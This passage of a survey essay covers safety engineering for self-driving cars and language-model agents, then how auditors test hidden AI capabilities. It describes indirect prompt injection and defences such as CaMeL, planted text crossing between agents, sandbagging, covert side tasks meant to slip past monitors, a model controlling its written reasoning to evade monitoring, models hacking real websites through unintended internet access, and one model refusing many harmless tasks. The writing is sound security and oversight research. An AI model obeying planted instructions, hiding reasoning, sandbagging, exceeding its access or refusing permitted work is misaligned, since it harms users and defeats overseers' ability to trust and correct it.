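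Measuring $c$ is also hard. In a million hours of driving, the camera and lidar systems would each fail about 100 times and would fail together perhaps once. To confirm that they fail together only once in 100 million hours, a tester would need hundreds of millions of hours of driving. The modular argument avoids testing on that scale only by assuming something about shared failures that takes just as much testing to verify.

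Some kinds of redundancy protect against more failures than others. Each Tesla has two chips with separate power supplies, and if one breaks down, the other can drive the car. Both run copies of the same networks, so the second chip protects against broken hardware but not against a scene that the networks misread. Lidar and radar work on different physical principles from cameras, so radar, for example, can track a moving object through fog or heavy rain. Even with different sensors, two detectors can miss the same things if their training data has the same gap.

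Shared causes can affect testing too. Tesla trains its simulator and its driving network on the same data, so an event missing from the data may be missing from both. Waymo derives its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving from one foundation model. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driver would be "grading its own homework". A critic from the same foundation model reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

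### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Even if nobody can fully inspect a learned driver, a developer can constrain it with a simple rule that anyone can check. The best-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. Under RSS, the car should never cause an accident and should make up for reasonable mistakes by other people. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, since a car that is boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. The car must keep its distance, avoid cutting in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, and take care where its view is limited.

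For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max brake}}} \right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max brake}}$. The rear car goes on accelerating at $a_{\text{accel}}$ until it responds, and then brakes at $a_{\text{min brake}}$. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

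Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 40 metres. It changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
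|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The response takes 1.5 seconds | 73 m |
| The front car is stationary | 65 m |

The proof that this works is short. Before the cars can collide, the distance between them must fall below the minimum. The minimum is defined so that the rear car still has room at that moment to respond and stop in time. If it always does so, it never hits the car in front, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap closes again. With several cars nearby, the system calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the rules for cars moving in the same and opposite directions through formal verification, in which every step of a proof must be mathematically exact.

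The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max brake}}$. A developer could set that value very high, but the car would then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep a 65-metre gap, which is impractical in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine how much risk everyone accepts to keep traffic moving.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

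A rule like this can work as a monitor while the car is driving. The network proposes a path, and the monitor calculates whether the car would keep at least the minimum distances. If it would, the car follows the path; otherwise a much simpler controller takes over, which in the lane example only has to brake at 4 m/s². Braking is enough because the minimum distance is the shortest at which it still prevents a collision. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and the simple controller, which are small, and treat the network as a black box.

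Every action the network proposes must pass through the monitor, and this kind of boundary makes a modular system easier to control. Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop" that checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws, but the layer is itself AI-based, and a learned monitor is harder to verify than a formula. Agarwal also points out that guardrails around an end-to-end model don't show why the model proposed a dangerous path, so engineers still have trouble finding and fixing the cause.

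Developers also have to decide which rules should have this authority. A monitor that forbade crossing into the oncoming lane would have sent the Tesla through the puddle. Limits based on physics are safer choices, because a collision is bad in any situation, while most road conventions have sensible exceptions.

False alarms are also a problem, because a monitor that reacts to objects that aren't there will make the car brake hard, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. Uber tried to address this with its one-second delay. Anthropic had a similar problem when its safeguards interrupted too many harmless sessions. It could loosen them gradually while watching for attacks, whereas a car has about a second to react.

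### When perception is wrong

The distance formula takes its speeds and positions from perception, so its result can be no more accurate than those inputs. Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 10 m/s but perception estimates its speed at 20 m/s. The monitor will accept a gap of 40 metres when the car behind needs 59. If perception misses a vehicle completely, the monitor cannot calculate a safe distance to it.

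In Tempe, a monitor that used Uber's own predictions would have found no conflict for the first four seconds, because the software kept placing Herzberg outside the car's path. By the time the software placed her partly in the path, she was about 30 metres away. Stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the rule would have reduced the speed of the impact but could not have prevented the collision.

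Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proof covers only planning, and they handle sensing separately with redundant subsystems, which they expect to validate on about 100,000 hours of recorded data. The overall guarantee therefore depends on the assumption about shared failures. The monitor's source of information also matters. If Waymo's validation layer relies only on the objects that the driving model detects, it will miss any object the model misses. A monitor with its own sensors and detector would be better protected, though it would cost more and could still share some failures with the driving model.

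### What the safety records show

Waymo has the strongest published record. Its vehicles drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo (2026) calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. These are the company's own comparisons, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

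Elluswamy reports that, over 10 billion miles, drivers using FSD were twice as safe as those driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. A person supervises the system in nearly all of those cars and can take over, so the figure measures the software and the person together. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so on easier roads.

These numbers are not a fair comparison of the architectures, because the two companies measure different things and their cars differ in more than architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, stay within chosen areas, and have nobody at the wheel. Tesla's customers sit at the wheel of cars that use cameras and can drive almost anywhere. Any of these differences could affect the numbers more than how the companies arrange and train their networks.

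Waymo's record also covers more than one architecture, since the software has changed over those miles. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Yoshida that a robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that he would be suspicious of anyone who claimed that the old safety data still applied. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and argue that changing even one line of the planning code means collecting the safety data again. That seems too strict for small changes, but reasonable for a new architecture.

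They also estimate that it takes about 30 million miles of driving to show statistically that a system causes no more deaths than human drivers, and about 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Waymo has driven nine times the first distance but less than 1% of the second.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, since Waymo could presumably test both designs with the same sensors on the same streets, which outsiders can't. But Waymo gave no figures with the claim, and Axios notes that a demanding standard benefits a company with a long head start.

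Official investigations have found problems in both kinds of system. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD in about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. Explicit checks should be good at enforcing a written traffic law such as the duty to stop for a school bus, but a check helps only if somebody has included that law and the system correctly recognises that the bus is letting children off.

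Outsiders have difficulty telling which design caused a failure. Missy Cummings, who researches robotics at George Mason University, noticed a series of videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic and suspected that end-to-end learning was the cause, but she was guessing at what software the cars were running.

### What regulators ask for

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard that covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a car can fully meet this standard and still crash because it makes bad decisions while working as designed. To cover decisions, a developer needs a broader safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

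UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both require the manufacturer to document its safety concept and an approval authority to audit the documents and test the vehicle. Neither requires a modular design. In practice, the developer of a modular system can submit test results for each part and an argument about how the parts combine, whereas the developer of a single network has to rely more on driving records and simulation. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a simulator that accurately predicts one driver's accidents may fail on a new driver that does something odd, because nobody has modelled how people react to it.

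Tesla has obtained approvals for FSD in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania, according to Elluswamy. The approvals cover the supervised version, in which the driver remains responsible, so they do not mean that regulators judged the network safe to drive on its own.

In the United States, manufacturers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing a self-driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary, according to a letter from NHTSA (2020). Such a requirement would have applied to Uber's testing unit, which Fortune reported had neither a formal safety plan nor a separate safety division when its car killed Herzberg.

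## Language-model systems built from several components

Developers of language-model products started with one large network and have added programs around it, whereas developers of self-driving cars have merged many small programs into a few large networks. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) pointed out that more and more of the best results came from systems of several interacting components. They expected these compound systems to keep their lead even as models improved.

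A typical system has a language model and a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and adds useful passages to the model's prompt. It also has tools, programs the model can call to do things like query a database or send an email. Ordinary code connects the parts and passes the result of each tool call back to the model. If the model uses each result to choose the next call until the task is done, developers call the system an agent.

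*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the builders of 86 agents in use or in pilot tests, and interviews with 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 59% used more than one model. Some teams sent simple subtasks to a cheaper model, and some kept an old model running because their prompts depended on its behavior. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In a common newer design, an agent called an orchestrator hands subtasks to other agents that have their own tools.

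Tools are separate objects, like files, so a developer can apply least privilege to them directly. An assistant without an email tool cannot send email, whatever its model has learned. Knowledge is harder to withhold this way, because anything the model has learned about virology, for example, can still appear in the text it writes.

### Instructions hidden in data

Giving a model tools may also let strangers use them. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone writes instructions into a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and that text as one stream of tokens.

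In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text. This was possible because database queries, unlike ordinary language, have a strict grammar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a language model can provably keep instructions and data apart.

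Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but persistent attackers can still succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others. Still, an attacker who can send a hundred emails would usually get through. Narisetty and colleagues also describe a study of twelve published defences that rely on training, prompting or detection. Published results for most of them showed almost no successful attacks, but attackers who knew how the defences worked broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

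### One email, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, separates instructions from data in the program around the models, without changing the models themselves. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" means security tags on pieces of data, not a model's abilities. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes.

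The first model, the planner, reads only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code with no AI, runs the program line by line. The planner never sees the notes. A second model, the reader, gets them along with the two questions. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to have a particular form, such as an email address.

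The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that documents may go only to addresses the user already trusts. If Bob's address is trusted, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can prompt the user for approval.

Suppose someone with access to the notes adds an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. An ordinary agent might follow it. In CaMeL, only the reader processes the instruction, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox.

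A subtler attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. Without the tags, the program would run as planned and send the document to the attacker. Willison had proposed the split between planner and reader in 2023, and the CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw in it. The tags fix the flaw by recording that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter stops to check it. The attacker could still change the title and make the assistant send Bob the wrong document, if the policy allows Bob to have it.

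### What the separation guarantees

Let $u$ be the user's request, $P(u)$ the program that the planner writes from it, and $x$ all the untrusted text that the system reads along the way. CaMeL is designed so that

$$\text{calls}(u, x) \in \text{Paths}(P(u)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

where $\text{calls}(u, x)$ is the sequence of tools the system actually uses and $\text{Paths}(P(u))$ is the set of sequences that the program allows. This property is called control-flow integrity. Training cannot offer anything like the words "for every $x$". A developer can test a trained model on a million planted instructions and still know little about the next one, whereas the guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the reader's answers.

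The untrusted text can still affect the program's values and which branch runs. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter is correct, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track secret information. If a secret condition makes the program skip a step that would have changed a variable, the variable keeps its "public" tag even though its unchanged value reveals the condition, so a later step can leak that information. The code that restarts the program after a failure creates a second leak. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the data, and an attacker who can trigger enough restarts can extract a whole secret this way.

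### What it costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat accounts, along with 35 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper's main result is that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. There were no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to prevent, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

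Later tests found a greater loss in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released CaMeL code on the whole benchmark through an adapter. CaMeL again stopped every attack, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. When Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them with its policies off and 38% with them on.

CaMeL is less capable than an ordinary agent partly because its planner has to write the code that handles each tool's output before any output exists, so it needs to know the format in advance. Sometimes the data show that a task needs an extra step, which an ordinary agent can add and CaMeL cannot. The policies can also obstruct honest requests, many of which require acting on untrusted data. For example, a user who asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file wants the money to go where the file specifies.

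These security results all come from a fixed set of attacks, as did the results for the twelve broken defences. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, using an attack designed to evade it. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one attack template.

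### Successors

Garby and colleagues built a replacement for CaMeL's interpreter, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks secrets and untrusted data correctly. Their agent first runs its program on simulated tools and can revise the program before it touches real data. The planner can also declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the payment details in a file.

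The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks when it used GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures were on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. No system that tracks where data came from can prevent this, because the user told the agent to follow the file. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to accept untrusted data, it resisted this attack but completed fewer tasks.

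They also worked out how much of the protection came from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that no sensible program for the task would contain. Separating the planner from the reader should therefore stop about two-thirds of these attacks without any tags or policies.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the program before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for one that disconnects a computer without approval. If it finds one, the planner gets that path as feedback and tries again. The diagram includes some paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT occasionally rejects a safe program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*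 (2025) presents another successor, FIDES, which plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to anticipate every window that might appear. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

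The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. A tool called `send_email` has an obvious meaning that a policy can refer to, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. An advertiser can make a banner look like a cookie notice, and a program with a step for closing cookie notices will click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps that the planner wrote. Neither of the extra checks they tried stopped it reliably.

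### Drexler's proposal

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for building all advanced AI from separate parts. He proposed that AI could develop as a large collection of services, rather than as the single agent pursuing long-term goals across every domain that many writers on AI risk had imagined. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources and time. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Some would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do anything a general agent could without containing such an agent.

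Later posts on AI safety forums added engineering arguments, including that specialised programs are more efficient. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT often made illegal moves at chess, while free chess programs could beat any human. A chess program also has a narrow interface. If there are 30 legal moves, its choice conveys about five bits ($\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$), which gives it little opportunity to do anything but play chess.

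Another argument draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in complex technology. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected when parts interact in ways their operators cannot follow and when failures spread too quickly to stop. Smaller AI modules could make both conditions less likely. Engineers could test each module separately, load it only when a task needs it, and add pauses for checks between modules.

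### General models inside the parts

The strongest evidence against this picture is that general models keep replacing separate components, as they have in self-driving cars. One language model can now translate, write code and read images. Specialised programs such as chess engines and calculators are still used, often as tools that a general model calls.

Even systems with many components tend to use general models for most of them. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, usually the most capable they could get. The study also found that 70% of teams used existing models without changing their weights. A "billing agent" and a "research agent" may therefore be the same network with different prompts and tools, in which case both have everything that network learned, including any knowledge of virology.

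Separating a system's components controls a capability only as far as the interfaces between them do. A reader model that can return only an email address can provide little information about virology, even if its training covered the subject. A planner has to write programs, so its interface can't be that narrow. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If the user asks for an exploit, nothing in the design stops the planner from writing one, so the developer still needs safety classifiers or a model without the capability.

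Drexler anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a translation service may need broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. This answers worries about an AI system's goals better than worries about its users, who may be able to get the knowledge out. A more practical reply is to apply least privilege to the models as well as the tools. As Willison notes, reading is easier than planning, so the reader can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. A developer could also use a model trained on filtered data, or one with its virology module deleted, for every part that does not need virology.

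A restricted service can contain a very capable model. Claude Security, for example, runs on Mythos but gives customers only its findings. This limits what customers can do but does not make the model less capable.

### The pull towards autonomy

Commercial pressure also works against bounded services. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted in Willison (2025), acknowledges that its patterns gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A customer who compares two assistants will notice that one finishes more tasks, but may never notice an attack that the other prevented. Requests for approval also annoy users, and people who see many of them start to agree without reading.

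Pan and colleagues' survey offers some evidence on the other side, since it found companies deliberately giving up capability to keep control of their agents. They limited the number of steps and had people check the results. But their main concern was reliability. Among builders of deployed agents, 80% said they wanted higher productivity and only 12% said they wanted to reduce risk. The study also ended in November 2025, and if companies restrict agents because of their mistakes, they will probably relax the restrictions as mistakes become rarer.

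Customers may also eventually have to give up very little for security, because the better a planner anticipates what could happen, the less is lost by planning in advance. If bounded services do the job just as well, Drexler's proposal doesn't depend on customers caring about safety.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll but cannot publish anything, while another can publish web pages but has no access to confidential data. Each might pass a safety test by itself, but together they can publish every employee's salary.

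Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states this formally. Start with a set $A$ of capabilities and a list of rules about which combinations make others possible. The closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is everything the system can eventually reach, and $A$ is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. If the only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give a forbidden capability $f$, then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

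Both sets are safe separately, but their union is not. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The framework adds a quick way to calculate the closure of a whole system, but only if someone has written down the rules. Those rules will omit any dangerous combination that nobody has thought of.

CaMeL itself has this problem. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built systems in which an orchestrator directs several agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent reads untrusted data and correctly treats it as data. The orchestrator then includes the data in a message to a second agent, which treats the message as a request from its user. Text planted in the data can therefore become an instruction without any agent breaking its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this is possible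 in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two channels. The receiving planner reads the instruction channel, and the interpreter keeps out anything that came from a tool. Untrusted values go in the other channel with their tags, and the planner can refer to them only by name. The researchers compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table gives the results as percentages, and the task figures are for runs without an attack.

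| Model | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, so individually safe parts are worth a good deal even without a guarantee for the whole. Every attack that remained crossed a boundary between agents in the way described above, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. Peters-Gill and colleagues call its extra cost modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but the two older models lost more than a third of the tasks they could still do. (Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks.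 On those it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.)

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would lower performance by 20 points with no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that CaMeL has no benefit, because large competitions in which attackers adapt to their target have found weaknesses in every frontier model tested. A guarantee is useful against attacks that the benchmark does not include.

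Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems in which every agent has a single superior and one interpreter design enforces the rules throughout. Agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals lack these clear boundaries, and extending the proof to them is still an open problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a monitor able to read every agent's context could treat a group of agents much like a single one. But the agents may belong to different companies, which makes the problem harder because each company has its own safety checks and no access to the others' data.

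## Auditing what a network or a system can do

When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust the others' claims about what their models can do, unless somebody can check. A government has the same problem with a published model that might be able to help someone modify a virus. One good answer is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because the inspector has to consider every prompt, tool and round of further training that might bring the capability out.

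### What a failed test shows

Suppose an inspector asks a model for a working exploit 300 times, and it fails every time. If its real chance of success on each attempt were $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ failures and no successes mean that, with 95% confidence,

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

The true rate could still be 0.5%, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then get about five exploits.

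This limit covers only requests like the ones the inspector tried, and small changes to a request can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The paper therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is hidden from an inspector who does not know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary.

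This definition suits a closed model, whose users can only send it text. The inspector needs a stricter one for an open-weight model, because a capability that returns after a few hours of fine-tuning is available to anyone who downloads the weights.

An audit can miss a capability because the right test does not exist yet. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model get past a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the skill came later.

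### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning improves the test because the inspector no longer has to guess the right prompt. To find out how well it works, Greenblatt and colleagues made models known to have a hidden capability. They trained a strong model to answer properly when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

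Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the skill on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Examples of one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even when the researchers had locked those other kinds with different passwords. An inspector may therefore not need a collection of dangerous examples to test for a dangerous capability. When the researchers had only poor examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill, provided the examples were not too poor.

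The method was less reliable when the examples were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, and adding more examples did not help. On one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers never brought the model up to the level it reached with the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues expected the most trouble with capabilities that exceed those of the people who write the examples. That worry was fairly remote in 2024, but it is less so for a model like Mythos 5, which outperformed specialised protein models at a task Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for. The experiments also don't show what a model could do with better tools, or after a fine-tuning run large enough to teach it something new.

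Password-locked models also differ from the case that worries people most, which is a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it. Researchers call this sandbagging. A password-locked model performs badly because researchers taught it a simple rule, and a sandbagging model might respond differently to fine-tuning. Anthropic's alignment researchers found signs in some of their audit runs that the model recognised that it was being evaluated. They chose their main case studies from transcripts in which it did not mention an evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

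### Whether Anthropic's models could hide what they can do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most detailed public argument on this point. The first claim in its case about misaligned models is that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without anyone noticing. If that is right, a model cannot do much sandbagging without being detected. The report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

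In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists four kinds of evidence for the claim. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping a secret out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to act.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, illustrates how such tests work. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and the model succeeds if it completes the side task unnoticed. On attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for the models before it. Neither searching for better prompts nor using a version trained to refuse less raised the rate significantly, so refusals alone are unlikely to explain the low score.

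Anthropic also acknowledges in the April report that it did no task-specific fine-tuning for these tests, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found it an effective way to bring out a hidden skill. Anthropic avoided the obvious approach, training the model against the monitor until it stops getting caught, because this would teach the model to hide better than it otherwise could and make its score too high. Anthropic thinks it would be more informative to train the secret into the model's weights. The secret is currently in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to mention it. Without task-specific fine-tuning, Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably tell that these tasks were tests.

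In August Anthropic listed several ways its argument could be wrong. Covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes or change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than it believes. As thezvi notes, Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about the strength of covert capabilities.

Thezvi's main objection is that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities could see through. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble elsewhere. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

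The argument is circular, but perhaps not hopelessly so. Models are likely to hide things badly before they hide them well, so tests on successive models should catch the clumsy attempts. The rise from 0% to 3.8% is the kind of early sign such tests should reveal. This reasoning holds only if the skill grows gradually, so the most serious weakness on Anthropic's list is the possibility of a sudden change with scale.

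Outsiders have had little chance to check this part of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an external review of it in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a report can find gaps in its argument but cannot run the missing experiment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms for future reviews.

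### Looking for a parts list inside the network

An inspector who could read a network's internals would not have to worry about whether it was performing as well as it could. Ideally, the inspector would have a complete list of the network's parts, each labeled with its function, and could check that none was for modifying viruses. Researchers have tried several ways to produce something like this list.

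Sparse autoencoders start from the activations. At a given layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers $a$, and a single number in that list usually means nothing by itself. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites $a$ as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad a = W_d\,f + b_d + \varepsilon$$

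Here $f$ holds the strength of each feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the features do not reproduce. Training makes $\varepsilon$ small while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Some features have clear meanings, such as a city or a type of bug in code.

The features are an imperfect parts list because $\varepsilon$ is never zero and could contain what the inspector is looking for. The list also depends on how the researchers made it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders pick up information that smaller ones miss, and that a single feature can often be split further. A feature for Einstein broke down into ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. For *Sparse Autoencoders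 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders had only about 30% of their features in common.

Even a perfect list of features would describe what the network represents, not what it can do. Rathi and Radford's filtered model could recognise medical questions well enough to refuse them, although it knew hardly any medicine. An inspector who found a "medicine" feature in it might wrongly conclude that it knew medicine.

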